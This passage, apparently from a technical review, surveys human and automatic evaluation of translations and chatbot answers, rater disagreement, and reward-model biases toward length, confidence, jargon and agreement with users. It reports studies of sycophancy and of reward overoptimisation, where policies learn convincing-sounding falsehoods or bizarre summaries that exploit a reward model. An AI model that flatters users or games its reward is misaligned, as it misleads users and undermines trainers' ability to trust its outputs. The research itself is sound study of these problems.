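The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation, whichever method they used. WMT's raters, who had put Human B last of the nine versions they saw, were crowd workers comparing each translation with a reference instead of the Chinese source, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference. The two sets of 0-to-6 scores, one from crowd workers and one from professionals, give a fairer comparison, although the crowd workers gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three.

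Crowd workers also saw much less difference between the translations. Their average English–German scores ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16. One of the English–German versions was a reference that linguists had reworded as much as possible. The professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human translations, but the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. WMT's raters, who had supplied fewer than one rating for every two segments, had put the reworded version last even though they were researchers and translators, so expertise alone does not guarantee a good ranking.

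*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers tested older translation systems. Those systems made more obvious mistakes, and people who can spot such mistakes may still be unable to tell which of two good translations is better.

The choice of raters also changes how good the metrics look. For English–German, the metrics in the 2020 round had an average system-level tau of 0.44 with WMT's ratings and 0.64 with the professionals' MQM scores. Almost all of them agreed with the MQM scores better than WMT's own raters did. But these figures cover only machine translations. When Freitag and colleagues added the human ones, the average tau with MQM fell to 0.12, because the metrics did not score the human translations as better. In Chinese–English, a metric that agreed perfectly with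 WMT's ratings would have made a similar mistake, ranking a professional's translation last.

### Agreement among professionals

Professional raters agree much more on how to rank systems than on how to score single translations. The two groups of professionals in the 2021 study ranked the systems almost identically, but their scores for single segments correlated with a tau of only about 0.5. Individual raters also differed in strictness, with average MQM penalties for Chinese–English ranging from 3.50 to 6.27. These differences had little effect on the ranking because each rater judged all ten versions of the same documents. Freitag and colleagues estimate that reproducing their full ranking with an expected tau of 0.9 takes 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

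In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. The annotators matched the experts' standard on only 54.7 per cent of pairs, and the best of them matched it on 61.3 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent if ties are rare.

Such ratings can still be useful because averaging cancels random errors in them, as it does in metric scores. If the whole spread is random error, the difference between one annotator's scores for two translations has an error of 15.6 × √2, or 22 points. If one translation is truly better by 2.6 points, the annotator will prefer it about 54.7 per cent of the time, and the average of ten annotators' scores will be higher for it about 65 per cent of the time. If one system is better by 2.6 points on average, a single annotator who rates both systems on all 217 source texts will rank them correctly about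 96 per cent of the time. Some of the spread actually comes from differences in strictness between annotators, which cancel when the same person scores both translations.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In the study of contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues showed raters some translations twice. When professional translators saw one translation at a time, each translator's two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7 points on average, about half the difference between two translators' scores. When several translations shared the screen, the quality of the others had a very small but consistent effect on a translation's score, and their order had almost none.

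For the 14 language pairs that used ESA in 2025, WMT collected two ratings of each translation. The second ratings arrived too late for most of the analysis, so the published figures for how well metrics agree with human raters are mostly based on a single rating of each translation. Lavie and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings contained similar amounts of error overall, 33.6 and 32.5 per cent. But the raters often marked different places. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared the marked passages in the same data and found an F1 of only 0.45, even though they counted two marks as matching if they shared a single character.

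Almaghout and colleagues, who work at Apple, also measured how well the scores agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

D(observed) is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same translation. D(expected) is the average squared difference between scores drawn at random from the whole set. If these are 400 and 900, alpha is 1 − 400/900, or about 0.56. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Researchers often require at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

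Agreement among human raters, measured by alpha, was below 0.667 in nearly all language pairs and kinds of text in the 2025 data. It was also well below 0.667 in the MQM data, which included Apple's own ratings for 70 language pairs. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, alpha was negative or close to zero. Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that 0.667 may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

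The main exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.90. Many of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and raters were told to give these zero. So many zeros make D(expected) very large, so alpha can be high even if raters disagree about the translations in the right dialect. Outlying systems inflated Pearson's correlation in a similar way.

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the raters significantly better than they agreed with each other in only 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly worse in 20. Even where the model did better, this is weak evidence that it can replace the raters, because they were inconsistent themselves. Models can still help find faulty ratings. For Hindi and Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one round of ratings than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in one of the rounds.

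### Confident wording

Raters are less likely to notice a factual error when the text sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to make some responses cautious and uncertain, and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

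| Instruction about tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses did contain fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so they are not neutral judges, but the gap between the two groups is large. The crowd workers also had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so they could have found many of the errors.

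Hosking and colleagues had other crowd workers rate the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5. These ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the response seemed. This does not show that assertiveness raises the ratings, because a good answer may also seem more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn only a small penalty for false statements, and a policy trained on its rewards could learn to make them sound convincing.

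An overall impression can also influence how people judge details. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, even though switching the request didn't change whether their facts were true.

### Agreement with the user

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in this way at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of it in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers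 then fitted this model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. The fitted α measures how strongly that feature predicts people's choices when the other features are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

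In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception with an explanation and one that agreed with it persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers did not hold the mistaken belief themselves, so flattery cannot explain their choices. They had no internet access, and the researchers had selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that people can fail to recognise a well-written falsehood, but not how often they reward agreement for its own sake.

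Agreeing with a user is often right, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less |
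|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one of two responses agreed with the user more, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is reasonable. For valid factual claims, the gap between the first and last columns was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena.

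The gap is more worrying when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may be defending their own views, whereas the crowd workers in HH-RLHF only imagined being the user. But the datasets also contain different questions and responses, so the comparison does not isolate the raters' role. Still, the variation between datasets makes it unlikely that a general human taste for flattery explains the results, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues also conclude.

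### Length, formatting and style control

Longer answers tend to get higher ratings. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred them until repetition became a problem. A model might therefore gain votes in Chatbot Arena by writing longer answers, or by adding headings, lists and bold text.

Style control, which the site's organisers introduced in 2024, estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models also use:

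log( P(A wins) / P(B wins) ) = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + … + γₖzₖ

Here, s is a model's strength, and each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature. For length, z can be the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. The program estimates the strengths and the γ values together from all the votes. It can separate the effects of strength and style because the same two models meet on many prompts, and the difference in style varies from prompt to prompt. Of the features the organisers measured, length had the largest effect.

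Suppose model A beats model B in 60 per cent of votes, which gives log odds of 0.405, and A's answers are always twice as long as B's, so z is 1/3. If γ for length is 0.9, length accounts for 0.3 of the log odds and strength for the other 0.105. If the answers were equally long, A would win only about 53 per cent of votes.

This correction can go too far. If A's answers are longer because they include a step that B leaves out, voters may prefer them for that step. But the formula doesn't measure completeness, so γ counts part of that preference as an effect of length, and style control then removes that part from A's score. The correction can also miss some effects of style. A confident tone, for example, still counts towards a model's strength unless the organisers measure it too. The ranking with style control is therefore a useful second estimate, but not necessarily closer to the models'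 true quality.

Stiennon and colleagues adjusted their summarisation results for length. This has the same weakness, since it may also remove credit for covering more of the post.

### Preference or shortcut

Readers may have good reasons to value length and structure, since a longer answer can explain more and headings help people find what they need. But judging whether an explanation is correct takes effort, and a hurried rater may assume that a long, tidy answer is better.

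People's choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can fit the same preference data, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look like one that contributes to it. Length is especially hard to classify because it can be related to quality in several ways.

The evidence that raters use confidence as a shortcut for judging quality is stronger than the evidence that they use length. When Hosking and colleagues made the tone more confident, crowd workers missed more errors. For length, the researchers only observed that ratings rose and then fell as texts got longer, which would also happen if readers wanted more information but disliked repetition.

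Length-matched pairs only partly show whether raters favor length itself. If a model's advantage disappears when both answers are equally long, the advantage was related to length, but it may still have been deserved. A better test would change length and content separately. Researchers could add empty sentences to an answer, and if raters preferred the padded version, that would be clear evidence that they use length as a shortcut for judging quality. Researchers could also compare two answers of the same length, one with more useful information.

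Expert raters help when other raters lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer well. If experts who have checked the facts still prefer the longer answer, it probably has real advantages. But experts may want more detail than ordinary readers do, so their preferences are not always the right standard.

Error marking makes raters give reasons for a low score. Freitag and colleagues believe this helps protect good non-literal translations, since a rater has to point to an actual mistake. It also changes what people attend to. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall ratings tracked errors more closely when the same person had just checked for them. But the crowd workers who missed so many errors in assertive text were also looking for errors, so marking works only if raters can recognise them.

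Researchers can test what people understand from a text instead of asking their opinion of it. For translation, Freitag and colleagues mention having people answer reading-comprehension questions or fill gaps in a reference with the machine translation as a hint. The same idea could be used to study length. People would read a short or a long summary of a drug trial, then say whether the drug improved symptoms. If the longer summary got higher ratings but no more correct answers, its extra length would have impressed readers without helping them understand the result. They might still have found it more pleasant to read, which a comprehension test would not measure.

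## What reward models respond to besides quality

People choose long, well-formatted or agreeable answers somewhat more often than others, sometimes for good reasons. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to give high scores to answers with these features even when the features don't improve the answer. Researchers have measured this for several features and tried to correct it by changing the training data and by adjusting reward models after training.

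### How a slight imbalance becomes a rule

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues counted features in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent.

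Suppose a reward model could detect only jargon. To best predict these choices, the Bradley–Terry formula needs a reward gap of log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18, in favour of the answer with jargon. The corresponding gap for lists is 0.64. Both gaps accurately predict how often people chose each kind of answer. But when developers use the reward to decide which of two answers is better, only the sign of the gap matters. If the answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always gets the higher score, although people chose such answers only 54.4% of the time.

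The better responses in the training pairs may happen to contain more jargon, just as they may happen to be longer. The reward model will then also give high scores to empty technical language. The usual checks for rater agreement may not remove this imbalance, because raters who work under the same conditions may have correlated biases, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out.

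### Pairs that differ in one feature

In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may also be better informed, so researchers need pairs that differ in only one feature. To make them, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add a feature such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than the original and a rewrite, because any incidental changes GPT-4o makes when rewriting are likely to affect both. In an example about exercise, the plain version refers to healthy blood pressure, and the version with jargon refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis".

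They built 100 such pairs for each of five features. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, the questions were about language-technology research, where vagueness is clearly a fault. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, scored the same pairs.

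| Feature added | Reward models scored it higher | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| List format | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. The rate was 12.6 per cent for lists, 40.6 per cent for sycophancy, and over 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness.

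The reward models' scores gave no useful indication of where people found jargon appropriate, which makes the jargon result worse than the table suggests. The models disagreed with people slightly more often than the 48 per cent or so expected if they had favoured jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs chosen at random.

The reward models strongly preferred lists, but people shared that preference, so it may not be a bias.

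An imbalance in the training data is also a poor explanation for the reward models' bias towards longer answers. People usually preferred the shorter answer in the test pairs, and the correlation between length and human choices was similar in the Skywork sample. The bias may have come from another feature correlated with length, or from the language models that the reward models were built from.

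Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75 per cent. The raters scored 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for sycophancy, so the majority vote is an unreliable standard for those features. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7 per cent, but the researchers rated those pairs themselves and knew what the pairs were testing.

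Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, far more often than people or reward models did.

### Repair by added training data

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the disagreement with people.

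| Feature | Change in how often models favoured it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with almost no change in scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models can identify the better response. The improvement came mainly from jargon and vagueness, the only features where the fall was statistically significant. Repairing length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well but lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9 per cent.

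The method replaces one imbalance with another because, in every new pair, the feature appears in the answer that people had already rejected. A reward model can therefore learn to penalise the feature even where it is useful. This may have happened with lists, which the reward models favoured as often as people did before the repair, but less often than people did afterwards.

Another approach is to build the reward from a list of named behaviours, each with its own weight, so that developers can see what it rewards. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a model to the choices of Gemma, a Google language model instructed to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy still received a positive weight. The researchers then fitted a second version in which undesirable behaviours could not have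 positive weights, which prevents the error only for behaviours on the list.

### Biases in newer reward models

Length is the best-known of these biases. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reported that length correlated with people's choices in preference data and with reward model scores. Developers have since selected training data to remove this effect, and some have overcorrected.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four newer ones, including the leader on the RewardBench2 benchmark. For each of many school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of about 171 words and with a version of that correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often.

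DeBERTa did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually scored the padded ones above the wrong answer. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias. They scored the short correct answer above the wrong one more reliably than they did the padded one, so adding words to a correct answer could drop its score below that of a wrong one. But on the varied responses in RewardBench2, the rewards of one of these models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still rose with length (correlation 0.27).

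Rewarding longer text can also be justified. Lamparth and colleagues cite findings that rewards rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the effect flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

All five reward models gave lower rewards to cautiously worded answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. When a correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. When the answer was wrong, every model still preferred the confident version, even though expressing some doubt makes a wrong answer better.

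To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and measured how often the model gave its highest score to the answer that agreed with the suggestion. Ideally, the model would always do so when the user was right and never when the user was wrong.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
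|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

These results look worse than those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models favoured sycophancy no more than people did. The two studies used different reward models and measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed how agreeable an answer sounded, while in this test agreeing with a wrong user meant giving up an answer the reward model had already ranked first.

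### Familiar styles

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards vary with how much a response resembles the writing of a particular language model. They measured this with next-token probabilities. For language model m, let s be the log probability that it gives to response y after prompt x, divided by the response's length in bytes. The relative familiarity of the response is

Δsₘ(x, y) = sₘ(x, y) − median of s(x, y) over the other language models

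Every language model assigns high probability to ordinary, predictable text. Subtracting the median removes this shared effect, so the difference measures how much more likely the response is under model m than under its competitors.

They calculated this for 4,800 responses with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then correlated it with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the language models. These stronger correlations account for roughly 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in how the responses rank.

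It is uncertain why reward models give higher scores to text that resembles the output of particular language models. A reward model may have learned to recognise the models that wrote the preferred answers in its training data. But if one language model writes better than the others, text that resembles its output will also tend to be better and deserve a higher reward. To separate these explanations, researchers could have one model rewrite another's answers in its own style, have people confirm that the quality had not changed, and compare the rewards before and after.

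### Corrections at scoring time

Retraining a reward model takes new data and computing time, so several teams have tried to correct models that are already trained. These corrections use the model's two-step calculation, which first turns a response into a long list of numbers, h, and then computes the reward as a weighted sum, r = w·h + b.

Fein and colleagues averaged h over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction for length. They removed the part of h along this direction before calculating a reward. This reduced the biases for length and cautious wording without much effect on accuracy. Removing the directions for length, caution and the order of the options together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing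 agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) changed the activity of individual neurons instead. Their method, CIRM, uses 500 example pairs to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words copied from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Whenever the reward model scores a response, CIRM replaces the activity of these neurons with their median values from the examples, so they have the same effect on every response. CIRM changes 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the reward model GRM and 0.085 per cent of those in another, FsfairX.

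The table compares RM-Bench results for CIRM and for a penalty of 0.001 points per character. The better response has the more elaborate style in the "easy" part of RM-Bench, while the worse response does in the "hard" part.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM with length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM with CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
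| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the trade-off between easy and hard pairs. It preserves accuracy on the easy pairs but changes it little on the hard ones, and the simple penalty had higher overall accuracy with both reward models. They also used the corrected rewards to label data for DPO. The resulting policies won more comparisons in three of four cases, by 1.5 to 2.7 points, but GPT-4 Turbo judged the comparisons and may have similar biases.

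Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, left h alone and changed the weights w. They considered seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each one, they trained a small network to detect the feature in h and calculated C, the direction in which h varies with it. The new weights are

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

Setting λ to 1 removes all linear correlation between the reward and the detected feature in the data used to find C. A smaller λ removes part of the correlation, and a larger one reverses it. Liu and colleagues chose the λ that changed the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than 2 percentage points.

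BiasReducer then chooses up to four of these corrections for each new set of responses. It ranks the features by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each correction would change the rewards. It doesn't need data on which responses people preferred. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models, with further training on additional preference pairs as a comparison.

| Test | Original models | Further training | BiasReducer |
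|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, superficial features | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

### A test built from real votes

Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 pairs of answers in Chatbot Arena votes, without rewriting the answers. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter answer, and the rejected one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The original reward models agreed with the voter only a third of the time, so they usually gave the longer answer the higher score.

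The test is good evidence that reward models and voters can disagree over style, but it is a poor measure of how often they do, because it leaves out every pair in which the voter chose the longer answer. A program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100 per cent. BiasReducer's gain of 18 points may therefore come partly from a general shift towards short answers. Testing it on a matching set in which voters preferred the longer answer would show how much accuracy it loses there.

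Selecting pairs by single votes also lowers the score a good reward model can achieve. Suppose 60 per cent of voters would prefer the longer answer in every pair of this kind. The test would include only the 40 per cent of votes that went to the shorter answer, so a reward model that correctly predicted the majority would get every pair wrong. A score below 50 per cent therefore does not necessarily mean that a reward model has misjudged what most people want.

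Standard tests can have the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2 for surface features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. In one of the benchmark's six parts, length and formatting were the strongest signs of a rejected response. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal separated preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly. A reward model can gain accuracy on such tests by learning these cues, so a stable score after a correction is only weak evidence that the correction did not harm the model's ability to assess quality.

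Correcting one feature can also leave a related one in place. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on reward models in which exploits of length and of sycophancy had nearly identical internal representations, and a detector trained on one also detected the other. This may explain why Liu and colleagues got better results from several corrections than from one.

### Creative writing without the surface cues

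If much of reward models' accuracy comes from surface cues and obvious errors, they should do badly when neither is available. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length.

Twenty language models wrote five responses to each request, in genres from poetry to advertising. An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the responses for language errors, factual problems or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative work good enough to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable and 1 meant formulaic. The test included a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least one point.

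The four standard reward models, which give each text a single number, chose the preferred text 52.7 per cent of the time on average. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9 per cent. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding did better, but one of them accounts for most of the difference.

| Scorer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B, standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
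| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, best LLM judge in English | 68.7% | 62.5% |

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that reward models that reason reach 81.8 per cent, but that is the best model's score in English. The three reasoning models average about 65 per cent across both languages. RM-Mistral-7B, a standard reward model, did as well in English as the second-best of them, with 62.6 per cent. That is well above chance, since guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always give between 47 and 53 per cent. The data may also contain a mistake, because AceMath and Skywork-Gemma, two unrelated models, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres.

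Reasoning did not consistently help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 per cent in English, and Claude 4 Opus with reasoning scored 61.0 per cent, which was lower than Doubao-1.5-Pro without reasoning. The ability to write out an argument therefore does not by itself explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B was so accurate.

Results also varied widely by genre. The best reasoning model scored 92.0 per cent on English poetry but 65.5 per cent on role-playing. AceMath's scores ranged from 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry to 61.5 per cent on Chinese role-playing. These differences probably exaggerate how unstable the models are, because some genres have very few pairs. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of 1/11, which implies that there were only 11 pairs and that AceMath would have judged two of them correctly.

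The texts were also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792. The difference favoured scorers that reward longer texts, but the standard reward models still did badly.

### Later results on stories

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward model more directly by building both from the same language models. Professional screenwriters chose between story continuations in 500 test pairs.

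| Language model | Standard reward model | Reasoning reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.1% | 68.3% |

The smallest reasoning model outperformed the largest standard one, which suggests that reasoning helped more than size. But the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because the reasoning models were given both stories at once, while the standard ones scored each story separately. The reasoning models were also trained on about 1,400 explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have taught them what to look for. Two general models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 60.0 and 62.0 per cent.

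*UniCreative* (2026) found a much smaller advantage for reasoning reward models over standard ones on another test of creative writing. Its reasoning reward model agreed with the preferred choices 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 78 per cent for the best standard models and 73.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Standard reward models can therefore accurately predict some writing preferences, and their near-random results on WritingPreferenceBench do not apply to creative writing in general.

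Accuracy also depends on who wrote the texts. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that one automatic method ranked 94 per cent of pairs correctly when language models had written both stories, but only 54 per cent when a person had written one of them. WritingPreferenceBench contains only text by language models, so tests on it cannot reveal this weakness.

### Divided taste

Low accuracy on creative writing might simply reflect disagreement among readers. Suppose that for every pair, 60 per cent of readers prefer one of the two texts. The majority of three annotators would side with those readers only about 65 per cent of the time, so even a perfect predictor of general taste could score no higher than that. For disagreement alone to explain a score of 52.7 per cent, readers would have to be split about 52 to 48.

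The annotators on WritingPreferenceBench agreed fairly well. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6, roughly the difference between publishable and predictable or formulaic work. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B also predicted 81.8 per cent of the English choices, which would be impossible if they were mostly noise. The model may have relied on length or another remaining cue, but the choices must have followed some pattern that the standard reward models missed.

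These annotators may have had different tastes from other readers, and that is harder to rule out. Only four people rated the English texts, after eight hours of training on a shared scoring guide. Reward models mostly learn from a much wider group, who may like a predictable story with a clear structure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model also reflects the preferences of its particular annotators.

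The results for English scripts fit this explanation. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges agreed with the annotators on fewer than half of the pairs, and three on only 17.4 per cent. Judges that could not tell the scripts apart would have agreed on about 50 per cent, so most of the judges probably shared a preference that the annotators did not. There were only about 23 pairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary readers would agree with the judges or the annotators. Asking new readers to choose between the same texts, without the annotators' training or scoring guide, would help to settle this.

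## Strong optimisation against a reward model

During training, a policy produces more and more of whatever earns a high reward, including text that the reward model overrates. Human ratings usually rise at first, level off, and eventually fall while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It also happened with ROUGE, but with learned rewards it usually starts later, after larger gains in human ratings.

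### The rise and fall of human ratings

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using an early version of their reward model. They varied the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so some policies changed much more than others. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that raters would like them better. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward was negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

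A heavily optimised policy produced bizarre summaries. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a crude plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a flatmate's rent followed almost the same pattern, with somebody acting "stubbornly" and "negatively effecting" something. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The human-judged pairs used to train the reward model probably contained nothing like them.

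### A reward model in place of raters

Measuring this curve precisely takes a great many human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human choices. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

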